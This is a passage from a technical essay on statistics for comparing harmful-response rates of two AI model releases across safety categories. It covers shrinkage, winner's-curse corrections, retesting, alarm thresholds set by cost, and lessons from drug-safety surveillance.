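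Default priors in software need the same scrutiny. In its two-model comparison, HiBayES uses a prior that puts about 95% of the probability on spreads below 0.2 in log odds. Thousands of responses per benchmark can outweigh that prior, but three harmful responses are too few to do so. With a tau of 0.1, the 1.5-point difference in the worked case would shrink to about 0.01 points.

Fitting the model also takes more care than applying a formula. The software draws random samples of plausible values for all the parameters, and this sampling can fail without an obvious sign in the results. Luettgau and colleagues run four independent sequences of samples, discard the first 2,000 draws of each, and check that the sequences agree. They also check for numerical errors called divergences, and sometimes have to rewrite the model in an equivalent form before it runs properly. A safety team would need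 someone who can make these checks for every release.

The largest obstacle for outsiders is that fitting a logistic model with prompt terms requires both models' verdicts on every prompt, while system cards usually give only rates and margins. In category A of the constructed example, the new model gave 25 harmful responses and the old one 11. If the models never failed on the same prompt, their verdicts differ on 36 prompts, split 25 to 11. If the new model also failed on all 11 prompts that the old one failed, the split is 14 to 0. The published rates are the same in both cases, but the raw odds ratio is 2.3 in the first and infinite in the second. Developers could resolve this without releasing any dangerous prompts by publishing a list of anonymous prompt numbers with each model's verdicts.

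## Correcting the selected difference, or measuring it again

Shrinkage lowers category A's estimate from 7 points to 4 because most of the other eleven differences are small. A fraud team might object that self-harm and election results aren't evidence about fraud. Other methods avoid this objection by correcting only for A having been selected because it had the largest observed difference. These methods need no prior and don't assume that categories resemble each other. Their guarantees hold for any set of true differences, including one in which a single category got much worse and the rest didn't change.

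### Conditioning on the win

If the developer reran the whole test with new prompts, A would sometimes come second, and nobody would then ask about it as the worst category. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) therefore look for an estimate that is valid across the reruns in which A comes out worst (*Inference on Winners*).

The runner-up in the example is B, at 4 points. Since the noise in A is independent of the noise in the other categories, the analyst can hold their results fixed and say that A wins whenever its observed difference exceeds 4. The calculation then runs as follows:

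1. Pick a candidate for A's true difference and draw the bell curve of observed differences around it, with a standard error of 2 points.
2. Cut off the part of the curve below 4, where A would not have won.
3. Find the share of the remaining area that lies above 7, the value actually observed.
4. Repeat for other candidates. The estimate is the candidate that gives a share of 50%, and the ends of the 95% interval are the candidates that give 2.5% and 97.5%.

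A candidate of 4 points gives 13%, and one of 6.8 points gives 50%, so the estimate is 6.8 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 10.9. Across the reruns in which A wins, this method gives an estimate that is too high half the time and too low half the time. Choosing the candidate that makes the observed 7 points most likely gives 6.6 instead.

This correction is tiny compared with the 3 points that shrinkage takes off. If A's true difference were 7 points, A would beat a 4-point runner-up in 93% of reruns, so its win is weak evidence of luck. The conditional method uses the other categories only to find the difference A had to exceed. Shrinkage also uses them to estimate how common large true differences are, and in this table they look rare. An analyst who thinks the other categories are informative about A should prefer 4.0, but otherwise has no reason to go below 6.8.

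The two methods' estimates can even move in opposite directions. The next table keeps A at 7 points and changes only the runner-up's result. Its hybrid column shows a variant of the conditional method described below.

| Runner-up (points) | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | 1.3 to 10.9 | 1.3 to 11.0 | 4.0 |
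| 6 | 4.9 | -8.0 to 10.6 | 0.0 to 10.7 | 4.5 |
| 6.5 | 1.9 | -22.6 to 10.1 | 0.0 to 10.2 | 4.7 |

As B's difference gets closer to the selected one, the conditional estimate falls, because we would expect a narrow lead from a modest true difference and some luck. The shrunk estimate rises, because a second large difference suggests that large differences are common.

The conditional intervals become very wide when the top two are close. For a category measured at 7 points, with a standard error of 2, the interval can include an improvement of 22 points, which no safety team would believe. The intervals are this wide because the part of the bell curve above the cut-off falls steeply, with almost the same shape, for every low candidate value of the true difference. An observation just above the cut-off therefore fits a true difference of -5 nearly as well as one of -15. Andrews and colleagues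 cite a proof that the average length of these intervals is infinite.

The same calculation works for other selection rules. Suppose the developer writes about A only because it passed the Bonferroni threshold of 5.7 points. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 5.7 lowers the estimate to 5.5 and gives a conditional interval from -4.9 to 10.7, which includes zero even though A passed a strict correction.

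### Hybrid intervals

Conditional intervals give a stronger guarantee than most readers need. They contain the true difference in 95% of the reruns in which fraud comes first, and also in 95% of those in which self-harm comes first. A weaker guarantee is that the intervals contain the true difference in 95% of all reruns, whichever category comes first. Andrews and colleagues recommend the weaker guarantee by default. It is enough for a developer who always discusses the worst category, but a developer who would discuss a bad result on fraud and leave out one on child safety needs the stronger guarantee.

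Their hybrid method gives the weaker one. It starts with 99.5% simultaneous intervals for all the categories. The interval for A runs from -0.1 to 14.1 points. The analyst then repeats the conditional calculation assuming that A's true difference lies inside this interval, at a slightly stricter level to allow for the 0.5% risk that it doesn't. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that this limits the width because, when the simultaneous intervals contain the true values, no measurement is very far from its true value, which rules out very low candidates for the true difference. The hybrid interval can never extend beyond the simultaneous interval.

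Andrews and colleagues applied the methods to data on 50 US commuting zones. In each zone, they chose the third of neighbourhoods whose children from poorer families had the highest incomes as adults. The estimated income advantage of the chosen neighbourhoods averaged 12.25 percentile points without a correction, 10.27 with the hybrid method, and 8.19 with the conditional method. The average interval was about 1 point wide without a correction, between 3 and 4 with the hybrid method, and about 20 with the conditional method.

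Their simulations with the same data also support the main argument for correcting the selection directly. Empirical Bayes with a bell-shaped prior typically had the smallest error of any method, but its 95% intervals contained the true value from less than 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the zone, while the hybrid intervals stayed very close to 95% in every zone. The failures look worse than they were because each estimate averaged many neighbourhoods. The empirical Bayes intervals were therefore only about 0.6 points wide, and a bias of one point was enough to make them miss the true value. In a table with standard errors of 2 points, the same bias would lower coverage much less.

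The hybrid method has its own weaknesses. In simulations in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022), its intervals varied a lot in width when candidates were close, and widened as the number of candidates grew. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) still found them narrower on average than the intervals from Zrnic and Fithian's method in every setting it simulated. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals too cautious, and no correction was best everywhere. The uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the options differed greatly, and repeated sample splitting had the least when they were similar. A developer who runs the test to find out how much the options differ would have trouble choosing between the two in advance.

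*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to every rank in a table, so a developer can correct its largest apparent improvements as well.

### The zoom correction

The Bonferroni interval for A, from 1.3 to 12.7 points, allows for any of the twelve categories having come first by luck. This makes it wider than necessary if some categories are so far behind that they could hardly have come first. The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian published in 2024, assigns almost none of the permitted 5% error to those categories and divides the rest among the ones that could plausibly have come first.

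The method changes nothing in the constructed example. In its simple version, the upper end of the interval moves only if the top category leads the bottom one by more than twice the Bonferroni margin (11.5 points here), and the lower end moves only if the lead exceeds four times the margin. The lead is 9 points. With 3,200 prompts per category and the same observed differences, the standard error would be 0.5 points, and the interval would be 5.7 to 8.0 instead of 5.6 to 8.4.

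The gains are larger when many candidates are weak. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous model responses, Zrnic and Fithian looked for every model that might have the highest true win rate. A Bonferroni correction left nine models, and the zoom correction left six. When they used the site's strength ratings instead of win rates, the Bonferroni correction left two models and the zoom correction left one.

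The zoom correction also works when the noise is not normal and the correlations between candidates are unknown, so it could help outsiders reading an automated audit, where the measures come from the same sessions. For a table with separate prompts in each category, the hybrid method is the better choice. Zrnic and Fithian consider it typically the most powerful option when the noise is close to normal and its correlations are known.

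A developer who discusses only the largest difference can also use a smaller multiplier than Bonferroni's. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) cites a proof that, with independent normal noise, 2.67 is enough for a table of twelve, instead of 2.86. A's interval is then 1.7 to 12.3 points.

### Choosing on one half of the prompts

In sample splitting, the developer picks the worst category on one half of the prompts and estimates its difference on the other half. Luck in the first half can't affect the second, so the ordinary estimate and interval are valid without special formulas. Prompts from the same scenario have to stay in the same half, because otherwise some of the luck carries over.

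Splitting the 200 prompts in half leaves 100 for measuring the selected difference. The standard error is then 2.8 points, and the interval extends 5.5 points on either side, only slightly less than the Bonferroni margin of 5.7 points, which uses all 200 prompts. The split also makes the choice of category less reliable. If one category is truly 4 points worse than another, it also measures as worse 92% of the time with 200 prompts, but 84% of the time with 100. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues based on a job-training trial, choosing a site on half the data lowered the true effect at the chosen site by about a quarter, on average. In a safety table, choosing a category on half the prompts would similarly miss the worst regression more often.

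Randomized selection separates choosing from estimating without new measurements. Zrnic and Jordan add noise to the results before picking the largest. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead pick a winner at random, with probabilities that strongly favour the highest scores. In their first simulated example, this method chose almost as well as taking the maximum and much better than splitting the data. Its intervals were shorter than the zoom correction's and about a sixth as long as plain conditional intervals. A safety team could use this method internally to decide what to investigate. It would be harder to defend in a system card, where readers could see that the developer had highlighted one category although another looked worse.

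### Repeated splitting and SIREN

The result of a single split depends on which prompts land in which half. SIREN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 and revised in November, repeats the split and averages the results. It is meant for developers who try many prompts or settings for a language-model system and then report the best score. Once the search has produced a fixed shortlist, the developer takes a separate pool of questions and splits it in half ten times. In each split, the developer uses one half to weight the candidates, with higher scores getting more weight, and the other half to measure the weighted average of their scores. Randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times gives an interval without rerunning the search.

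Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. They combined the two subjects with eleven open-weight models, two tuning methods and four budgets, for 176 combinations. Compared with a common reference, the best candidate's score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's estimate was off by at most 0.2 points on average. In 109 of the 176 combinations, the best candidate's score correctly showed whether tuning had helped, and SIREN's estimate did so in 167.

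These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because they are measured against the performance of SIREN's own weighted mix. With the paper's settings, a candidate that is 10 percentage points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight. The mix is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the best candidate should score higher than that. The revised paper makes a fairer comparison by checking each method against fresh-data performance under its own rule. By that measure, the best candidate's uncorrected score was already accurate on these data, with a mean error of 0.22 points compared with 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods got the direction right in 165 cases.

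SIREN's guarantee takes the shortlist as given, so it does not cover luck in the search that produced the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work, and they tested accuracy on benchmarks, not differences in harmful responses. Applied to a safety table, the method would also produce a weighted average of categories such as fraud and self-harm, which is not a category that any team can work on. Averaging makes sense for tuned prompts because a developer can deploy a mix of them by choosing among them at random. Picking the single worst category in each split avoids mixing categories within a split, but if category A is picked in seven splits and category B in three, the average across splits is still not an estimate for either one.

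### Writing new prompts for the flagged category

If a developer can write more prompts, it makes sense to choose the category using all the existing ones and then test it again on new ones. For category A, 200 new prompts would add only a twelfth to the original 2,400. The new result would be an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 points. Averaging it equally with the old result would halve the noise variance but bring back half of the overstatement.

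A retest also provides a check on the raw and shrunken estimates. The raw estimate predicts a new result of 7 points. Both tests have a noise variance of 4, so the 95% range is 7 ± 1.96 × √8, or about 1.5 to 12.5 points. The shrunken estimate predicts 4.0 points. The remaining variance in A's true difference is 2 and the new noise adds 4, so the range is 4 ± 1.96 × √6, or about -0.8 to 8.8 points. Any result between 1.5 and 8.8 points is compatible with both predictions.

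If the true difference is 7 points, the developer needs a standard error of 1.07 points (the 3-point gap divided by 2.8) to have an 80% chance of rejecting a difference of 4 points at the 5% level. That takes about 700 new prompts. A 95% interval too narrow to contain both 4 and 7 takes about 1,400.

A retest of one category can't show which method is better, however many prompts it uses. Before the retest, shrinkage puts A's true difference between 1.2 and 6.8 points, and the ordinary interval puts it between 3.1 and 10.9, so a true difference of 5 would fit both. The methods make different predictions about many selected categories, so a fair test needs several of them. If the predictions differed by 3 points each time and shrinkage was right, seven retests of 200 prompts each would have about an 80% chance of ruling out the raw predictions. A company that retested its worst category at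 every release would collect this evidence anyway.

A disappointing retest is not always due to selection. In the job-training trial that Andrews and colleagues reanalysed, one of 13 sites raised participants' earnings by $6,547 over two years, while the next best raised them by $2,093. A replication at 12 other sites found a loss of $1,135. Correcting for the winner's curse changed the top site's estimate by at most $3 because its lead was so large. The replication result also fell outside the range that the corrected method predicted, so the programme probably worked differently at the new sites.

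New safety prompts can differ from the old ones in the same way, for instance by being less provocative. For category A, the conditional version of this forecast runs from 0.5 to 12.5 points. If a retest on 200 prompts came out below 0.5, that would suggest the new prompts measure something else. The developer could guard against this by having the same people write both sets to the same instructions, or by writing all the prompts at the start and holding some back. Neither precaution would reveal a consistent grading error by the judge model.

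Category A may also not have the largest true difference. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that, on simulated data calibrated to a public leaderboard, the top-ranked language model was truly the best at most 58% of the time when the prompts were redrawn. This is a reason to retest several of the worst categories. The developer should then publish all the new results, because reporting only the largest new difference would reintroduce the winner's curse.

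## Treating the worst category as the one that counts

A safety team may care more about finding the one category where the new model does serious harm than about estimating all twelve accurately. If the new model helps criminals run frauds, its better record on self-harm doesn't help the victims. For such a team, the usual argument for shrinkage uses the wrong measure of error. The James-Stein theorem concerns total squared error, which counts a 3-point overestimate in a harmless category the same as a 3-point underestimate in a dangerous one.

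### What shrinkage does to a true outlier

Shrinkage lowers the average error across categories but raises the expected error for those whose true difference is far from the mean. In the constructed example, the formula moves each difference halfway towards 1 point. This reduces the expected squared error for any category whose true difference is between -2.5 and 4.5 points, which covers about 92% of categories if the bell curve is right. It increases the error for the other 8%, half of which are the worst regressions. If a category truly got 9 points worse, the raw difference would typically be off by 2 points, while the shrunken difference would average 5 points and typically be off by 4.

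Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the team sees only observed differences, so it can't know which categories have a true difference of 9 points. Among categories observed at 7 points, the shrunken estimate of 4 is right on average. The objection and the reply are both correct, but the reply depends on the prior. If a change in training broke one safeguard and left everything else alone, the other eleven categories provide little information about the affected one, and its shrunken estimate will be too low.

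### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris addressed this problem in two papers, in 1971 and 1972, before they applied their remedy to Roberto Clemente's batting average. They point out that the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior mean. Their "limited translation" estimators are a compromise between that estimate and the raw measurement. In the simplest version, no estimate may move further than a chosen limit from the raw measurement.

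If the limit is c standard errors, the expected squared error for any category, however extreme, is at most (1 + c²) times that of the raw difference. The next table shows the effect of different limits in the constructed example, treating the prior as known.

| Largest allowed move | Worst expected squared error (raw = 1) | Share of the average error reduction kept | Estimate for A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
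| 0.5 standard errors (1 point) | 1.25 | 72% | 6.0 |
| 1 standard error (2 points) | 2 | 94% | 5.0 |
| 1.5 standard errors (3 points) | 3.25 | 99% | 4.0 |
| No limit | unbounded | 100% | 4.0 |

A limit of one standard error seems worthwhile, since it gives up only 6% of the benefit and puts a firm bound on the damage. It does bring back some of the winner's curse. If the bell curve is right, the capped estimate for the top category is too high by about half a point on average, compared with 2.3 points for the raw difference. A team that worries only about missed regressions could also apply the limit only to downward moves and let apparent improvements shrink freely.

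A 2-point limit affects only the estimates that the formula would move by more than 2 points, so category B's estimate stays at 2.5. If B is a serious regression that happened to get a low measurement, the limit won't help the team find it.

### Setting the alarm by cost

Another approach, from decision theory, is to leave the estimates alone and change the rule for acting on them. Whether to investigate depends both on what is probably true, which the estimates describe, and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

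Suppose a regression is serious if the true difference exceeds 5 points, and missing one is nine times as bad as investigating a category without one. Let p be the probability that a category has a serious regression. Ignoring the category has an expected loss of 9p, and investigating it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Investigating has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 10%. In general, if a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R).

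The next table gives the probability of a serious regression in each category. The raw column uses a bell curve centred on the observed difference, which assumes that all true differences were equally likely beforehand. The shrunken column uses the estimates from the normal model.

| Category | Observed difference (points) | Chance of a serious regression, raw | Chance of a serious regression, shrunken |
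|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 84% | 24% |
| B | 4 | 31% | 4% |
| C | 3 | 16% | 2% |
| D, E, F | 2 | 7% | 1% |

A team would investigate A under either method, even though A's shrunken estimate of 4 points is below the 5-point line. This answers part of the worst-category argument, because a team can still act on the risk of something worse when the estimate is modest. The methods differ on B and C, where only the raw probabilities are above 10%.

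If the normal model is right, following the raw rule wastes a lot of work. Across 100 tables like this one, about 27 categories would have a serious regression.

| Rule | Investigations | Serious regressions missed | Total cost (one false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability above 10% | 367 | 2 | 355 |
| Shrunken probability above 10% | 73 | 12 | 165 |

The shrunken rule's total loss is less than half the raw rule's, but it misses 12 of the 27 serious regressions, which many safety teams would find unacceptable. Those teams must consider a miss worse than nine false alarms, and they should lower the threshold. When all the standard errors are equal, shrinkage doesn't change the order of the categories, so each rule is a cut-off on the observed difference. The raw rule investigates anything above 2.4 points and the shrunken rule anything above 5.4. For the shrunken cut-off to fall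 to 2.4, a miss would have to count nearly 100 times as much as a false alarm, so a team that sets the ratio at nine to one but uses the raw rule is acting as if it were about 100 to one.

This reply's weak point is that it needs the probability of an extreme value, and twelve rows give little information about extremes. Category B's 4% assumes that the true differences have a standard deviation (tau) of exactly 2 points. If tau were 2.7, which is also consistent with the table, B's probability would be 10%. If all values of tau are treated as equally likely beforehand, then averaged with weights for how well they fit the data, B's probability is about 7%. A prior that allows for occasional outliers would change the figure again. A team that can't settle on a prior could investigate whenever any reasonable prior puts the probability above the threshold, or retest B on new prompts.

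### Drug-safety surveillance

Drug regulators have used empirical Bayes to search for rare harms since the late 1990s, so their experience is the closest precedent. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, which had more than seven million drug reports by 2014, according to its white paper *Data Mining at FDA*. Analysts arrange the reports in a table with a row for each drug and a column for each type of event, and look for drugs and events that appear together unusually often.

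The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. If 4% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 4. It is very unstable when there are few reports. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) describes a table with millions of cells, most of which contain 0 or 1, and recommends ranking the cells with an empirical Bayes model.

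The resulting method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, compares the number of reports for each pair with the number expected if drug and event were unrelated. It assumes that the count varies randomly around the expected number times a true ratio, and that the true ratios follow a distribution that the analyst estimates from the whole table. With one simple prior for the true ratios, a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and the weight of one expected report, the shrunken ratio is

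(reports + 1) / (expected reports + 1)

One report where 0.0001 were expected gives a raw ratio of 10,000 and a shrunken ratio of 2. Twenty reports where 2 were expected give a raw ratio of 10 but a shrunken ratio of 7. The real method mixes two gamma distributions and pulls isolated reports even closer to 1.

An analyst usually flags a pair only if the lower bound on its true ratio, the value it has a 95% probability of exceeding, is at least 2. In the simple version above, this rule flags the pair with twenty reports, whose lower bound is 4.7, but not the pair with a single report, whose lower bound is 0.4. In *Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations*, Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill (2002) found that the rule flagged 3.4% of the 1.2 million pairs in the FDA's data, or about 40,000. That is still a large number, which explains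 why the agency wanted a strict rule.

Under the threshold formula, a 95% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. The worst-category argument supports the opposite weighting. In the constructed example, a similar rule might require a 95% probability that the true difference exceeds 2 points. Category A's shrunken probability is 92%, so a team that copied the drug rule would investigate nothing.

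### What the strict alarm missed

In *Safety Related Drug-Labelling Changes* (2004), Hauben and Reich, who worked at the drug company Pfizer, tested the rule on known problems. They collected 136 drug-event pairs that had led to side effects being added to US drug labels during seven months of 2001, and checked when each method would first have flagged each pair. The unshrunken rule required a reporting ratio above 2 and a chi-squared statistic above 4, a standard test of whether the excess is more than chance.

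| Result | Drug-event pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged by both rules | 40 |
| Flagged by the unshrunken rule only | 37 |
| Flagged by the shrunken rule only | 0 |
| Flagged by neither | 59 |

The shrunken rule found about half as many real harms as the unshrunken rule, and the pairs that only the unshrunken rule caught included medically serious events. When both rules flagged a pair, the unshrunken rule flagged it earlier in 32 of 40 cases, and by at least two years in 23 of them.

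Shrinkage alone may not explain this poor result, because the study compares two complete alarm rules and the shrunken one required much more certainty. The study also included only pairs that had led to a label change, so it could not count false alarms. A rule that flagged every pair in the database would have caught 129 of the 136, missing only the seven with no reports. Hauben and Reich describe their data as a case series and don't recommend either method over the other. They also note that companies sometimes add an event to a label for legal or regulatory reasons, without good evidence that the drug causes it.

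Later research suggests that the threshold matters more than the shrinkage. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* (2017) summarises a European project that compared detection methods. The project concluded that analysts can choose among the statistics largely for convenience, and should set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of alarms and the staff available to check them. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes a comparison across several databases in which no algorithm was consistently best, and higher sensitivity often meant more false alarms. These findings indicate that shrinkage was not the main cause of the missed signals, but they also give little reason to expect it to find more real harms than a simpler method with a well-chosen threshold.

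The strict rule fails in other areas too. FDA staff applied it to 23 medication-error problems that reviewers had already found, such as patients confusing two similar packages. It flagged 12 by the quarter in which reviewers had logged the problem and four more later, but it never flagged the other seven. The agency can tolerate this because reviewers also read individual reports, and an alarm only starts an investigation.

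### Adverse events in clinical trials

A randomised drug trial resembles a safety comparison of AI models more closely than a database of voluntary reports does, because it compares two groups, one on the drug and one not, across dozens of types of adverse event. In 2004 the statisticians Scott Berry and Donald Berry proposed a hierarchical model for such data. It groups events by body system, such as the heart or the skin, and shrinks each event's effect towards those of related events. It also gives each effect some probability of being exactly zero, so the model can shrink most effects almost to nothing while leaving a few large.

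Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, tested this model on simulated trials with 45 types of event, where the drug truly increased nine of them. The Bayesian models flagged an event if the probability of an increase was above 95%. The next table shows the results for 500 trials with 450 patients per group, and its last column applies the nine-to-one ratio.

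| Method | Real effects missed (of 4,500) | False alarms (of 18,000) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 126 | 682 | 1,816 |
| Bonferroni | 1,242 | 12 | 11,190 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 478 | 114 | 4,416 |
| Berry and Berry | 197 | 9 | 1,782 |
| Same model without exact zeros | 8 | 582 | 654 |

Berry and Berry's model had fewer false alarms than Bonferroni and missed less than a sixth as many real effects. But when a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, its total loss is about the same as with no correction, and the version without exact zeros has a far lower loss than either. Both corrections for multiple comparisons do badly because they miss so many real effects. A safety team that mainly fears misses has more reason to avoid Bonferroni than shrinkage.

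The simulation favours the hierarchical models because seven of the nine real effects were in the same body system, where they could reinforce each other. The other two shared a system with two unaffected events. Carragher doesn't report misses separately for these two, but if they accounted for all 197 misses, the Berry and Berry model missed them about a fifth of the time. That rate would be the better guide to a safety table in which only one category fails. Carragher found smaller differences between the methods when the events were independent. In another simulation, *Evaluation of statistical methods for safety signal detection* (2014), Benjamini-Hochberg and a version of it that uses groups of events did best overall among eight methods, one of which was a Bayesian hierarchical mixture model.

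### Counting severity

A nine-to-one weighting for every category is too crude, because a harmful response about biological weapons can do far more damage than one about illegal gambling. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those justify the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They recommend borrowing from safety engineering, which defines risk as severity times likelihood.

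Severity can matter more than the choice between raw and shrunken estimates. In a demonstration on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert four levels of severity into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose harmful responses typically have a weight of 0.1 in category A and 0.4 in category B. Multiplying these weights by the shrunken differences gives 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, and using the raw differences gives 0.7 and 1.6. B ranks as worse either way, though A has the larger regression and is the only category whose difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

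A pass-or-fail rate can also hide a regression completely if the new model fails as often as the old one but gives more usable instructions when it does. No statistical method can recover that difference, because the grader didn't record it. Grading severity solves this but adds noise, since one response at the top level counts as much as ten with a weight of 0.1, and a few responses can decide the result. A team could instead keep the simple rates for estimation and use severity to set each category's threshold for investigation. At a ratio of 99 to one, the threshold is 1%, so even category C, with a shrunken probability of 2%, would deserve an investigation.

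### Where model releases differ from drugs

Both fields must choose a few leads from a table of noisy comparisons and rely on people to check them. The FDA states that a statistical signal alone cannot establish that a product caused harm, and its staff review individual cases, much as policy experts read transcripts.

The most important difference is the amount of data behind the prior. The FDA's method estimates the distribution of true ratios from more than a million drug-event pairs, whereas a system card may have twelve categories, or 60 measures from the same sessions. A drug regulator can learn from the data how common extreme values are, while an AI developer mostly has to assume it. Records of differences from earlier releases would help if the developer used similar tests each time.

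In other respects, a safety test has better data than a database of drug side-effect reports. Those reports are voluntary, and they don't show how many people took each drug without harm. Shrinkage reduces the noise in such data but not the bias from who chooses to report. In a safety comparison, both models answer the same prompts, so the analyst knows how many responses there were.

Reports about a drug accumulate for decades, so a strict rule that misses a problem this year may detect it later, as the shrunken rule did in most of the cases where Hauben and Reich found a delay. Developers replace their models within months, so a regression flagged two years late is a miss. A developer can also write 200 more prompts for a doubtful category before release, while a regulator has to wait for new reports. Investigating a possible problem is therefore less of a burden, relative to the harm of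 missing one, than it is for drugs, which is a reason to set a much lower threshold than the FDA's 95%.

Drug researchers can also check their thresholds against label changes and other records of harms they later accepted as real. To do the same, a developer would have to record every category it investigated or dismissed at each release, then note which ones caused trouble once people were using the model.

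## Does a shrunk estimate still need correcting for selection?

The formula that gives category A a shrunken estimate of 4 points does not account for A having come out worst of twelve. If the prior is right, the estimate needs no further correction. Statisticians have argued since 1994 about what happens when the prior is wrong, or when the analyst has to estimate it.

### The case that selection doesn't matter

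Philip Dawid set out the argument in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994). A Bayesian analyst estimates A's true difference using all twelve observed differences. The analyst can already see that A's is the largest, so learning that the developer chose A for that reason adds no information. Someone who had always planned to look at A should reach the same conclusion as someone who picked it from the table, because they have the same data.

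The paradox appears when the prior is vague, meaning that the analyst treats all true differences as equally plausible beforehand. The Bayesian interval for A is then identical to the ordinary 95% interval. Statisticians agree that the ordinary interval is unreliable for the largest of twelve differences, so it is odd that the same interval should be reliable when a Bayesian derives it.

The problem is the flat prior, which stops being neutral once there is selection, as García Rasines explains to students in *Notes. Week 5*. It puts nearly all its weight on true differences much larger than the noise. If the differences were that far apart, noise would rarely decide which ranked first. An analyst who believed this would be right not to adjust, but nobody expects two successive models to differ by 50 points in a typical safety category.

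A simulation in Yekutieli (2008), *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows how much the prior matters. It generated 100,000 effects, most of them small, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected 932. With the correct prior, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 888 of the selected effects, or 95.3%. With a flat prior, they contained the true value for 95.1% of all effects but for only 610 of the selected ones, or 65.4%. The data and the selection were the same both times, so Dawid's claim held in this simulation only with the correct prior.

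In a comment on Senn's (2013) blog post *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid acknowledged that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can enormously increase how sensitive a Bayesian result is to its prior.

### What a known prior takes for granted

The statistician Stephen Senn explains why the other categories drop out of the calculation. An analyst who states that true differences follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 4 claims to know their distribution perfectly, as if they had measured thousands of categories with unlimited prompts, so eleven noisy rows add nothing to that knowledge.

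Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates this with a simulation of ten drugs in which the noise variance is four times the prior variance. In 500 runs Senn picked one drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the largest measured effect. The selected drugs had larger measured effects, but the true effect rose with the measured effect at nearly the same rate in both groups, by 0.20 points per point among the selected drugs and 0.19 among the random ones. The theoretical value is 0.2 for both.

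Senn then supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. The other drugs' results now affect the estimate for each drug, because they help to estimate that average. In one example, a drug's measured effect is 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. Without classes, the estimate of the drug's true effect is 2. With 100 drugs in the class, it is 1.0 if all the prior variation lies between classes and 2.2 if only a quarter does. Senn finds this dependence disturbing, because the variation between classes can't be estimated from an experiment on one class.

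In a safety table, the release corresponds to the chemical class. Shrinking towards the table's mean makes sense if the average change varies a lot between releases, and shrinking towards zero makes sense if it barely varies. The choice moves A's estimate from 4.0 to 3.6 points. Records of earlier releases could show how much the average change varies, but a single table can't.

*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) attributes the paradox, as Senn does, to priors that treat the parameters as independent. This is slightly overstated, because in Senn's own formula for the class model, the other drugs' average affects the estimate, but whether the drug came first is still irrelevant once the analyst knows that average.

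Senn's blog post adds a case in which a Bayesian must adjust for selection. Someone takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. All ten groups measure the same true effect, so the nine unreported averages are also direct evidence about it. A developer who ran the fraud test ten times and published one run would create the same problem, and no prior on differences between categories would fix it.

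### Many releases, or one comparison repeated

Yekutieli uses an example about students to turn this exception into a general distinction. True ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, an exam adds noise with the same variance, and students who score above 0 go to college. A college professor who meets a student with a score of 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5, the ordinary shrunken value. A high-school teacher whose school allows predictions only for students who can get in should estimate 0.10 from the same score.

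Yekutieli calls ability a "random" parameter in the professor's case. Students and their scores are selected together, so few weak students reach the college classroom. In the teacher's case, ability is a "fixed" parameter, which means the analyst keeps the same student and redraws the exam score until it passes. Weak students are then as common as in the whole school, and they pass mostly by luck. To adjust for this, the analyst divides the weight on each possible true value by the chance that this value leads to selection.

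A safety team would be doing the equivalent if it reran the fraud test on new prompts until the new model looked significantly worse, then reported only that run. If that run showed 7 points, with a threshold of 3.9, the adjustment would lower the estimate from 4.0 to 2.7 points.

A developer who runs the whole test once and discusses the worst category is doing something different. Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for online experiments. Given a good prior, a company that tests many different product changes and launches the best needs no extra adjustment, but it does need one if it tests the same change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests.

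Yekutieli would apply the adjustment more widely, because each of Senn's drugs has one true effect that stays the same each time it is measured. For two drugs measured at 0 and 2, Yekutieli's adjustment lowers the estimate for the better drug from 0.4 to 0.16. The true difference on fraud between two particular models is also fixed, so the same objection applies to that comparison too.

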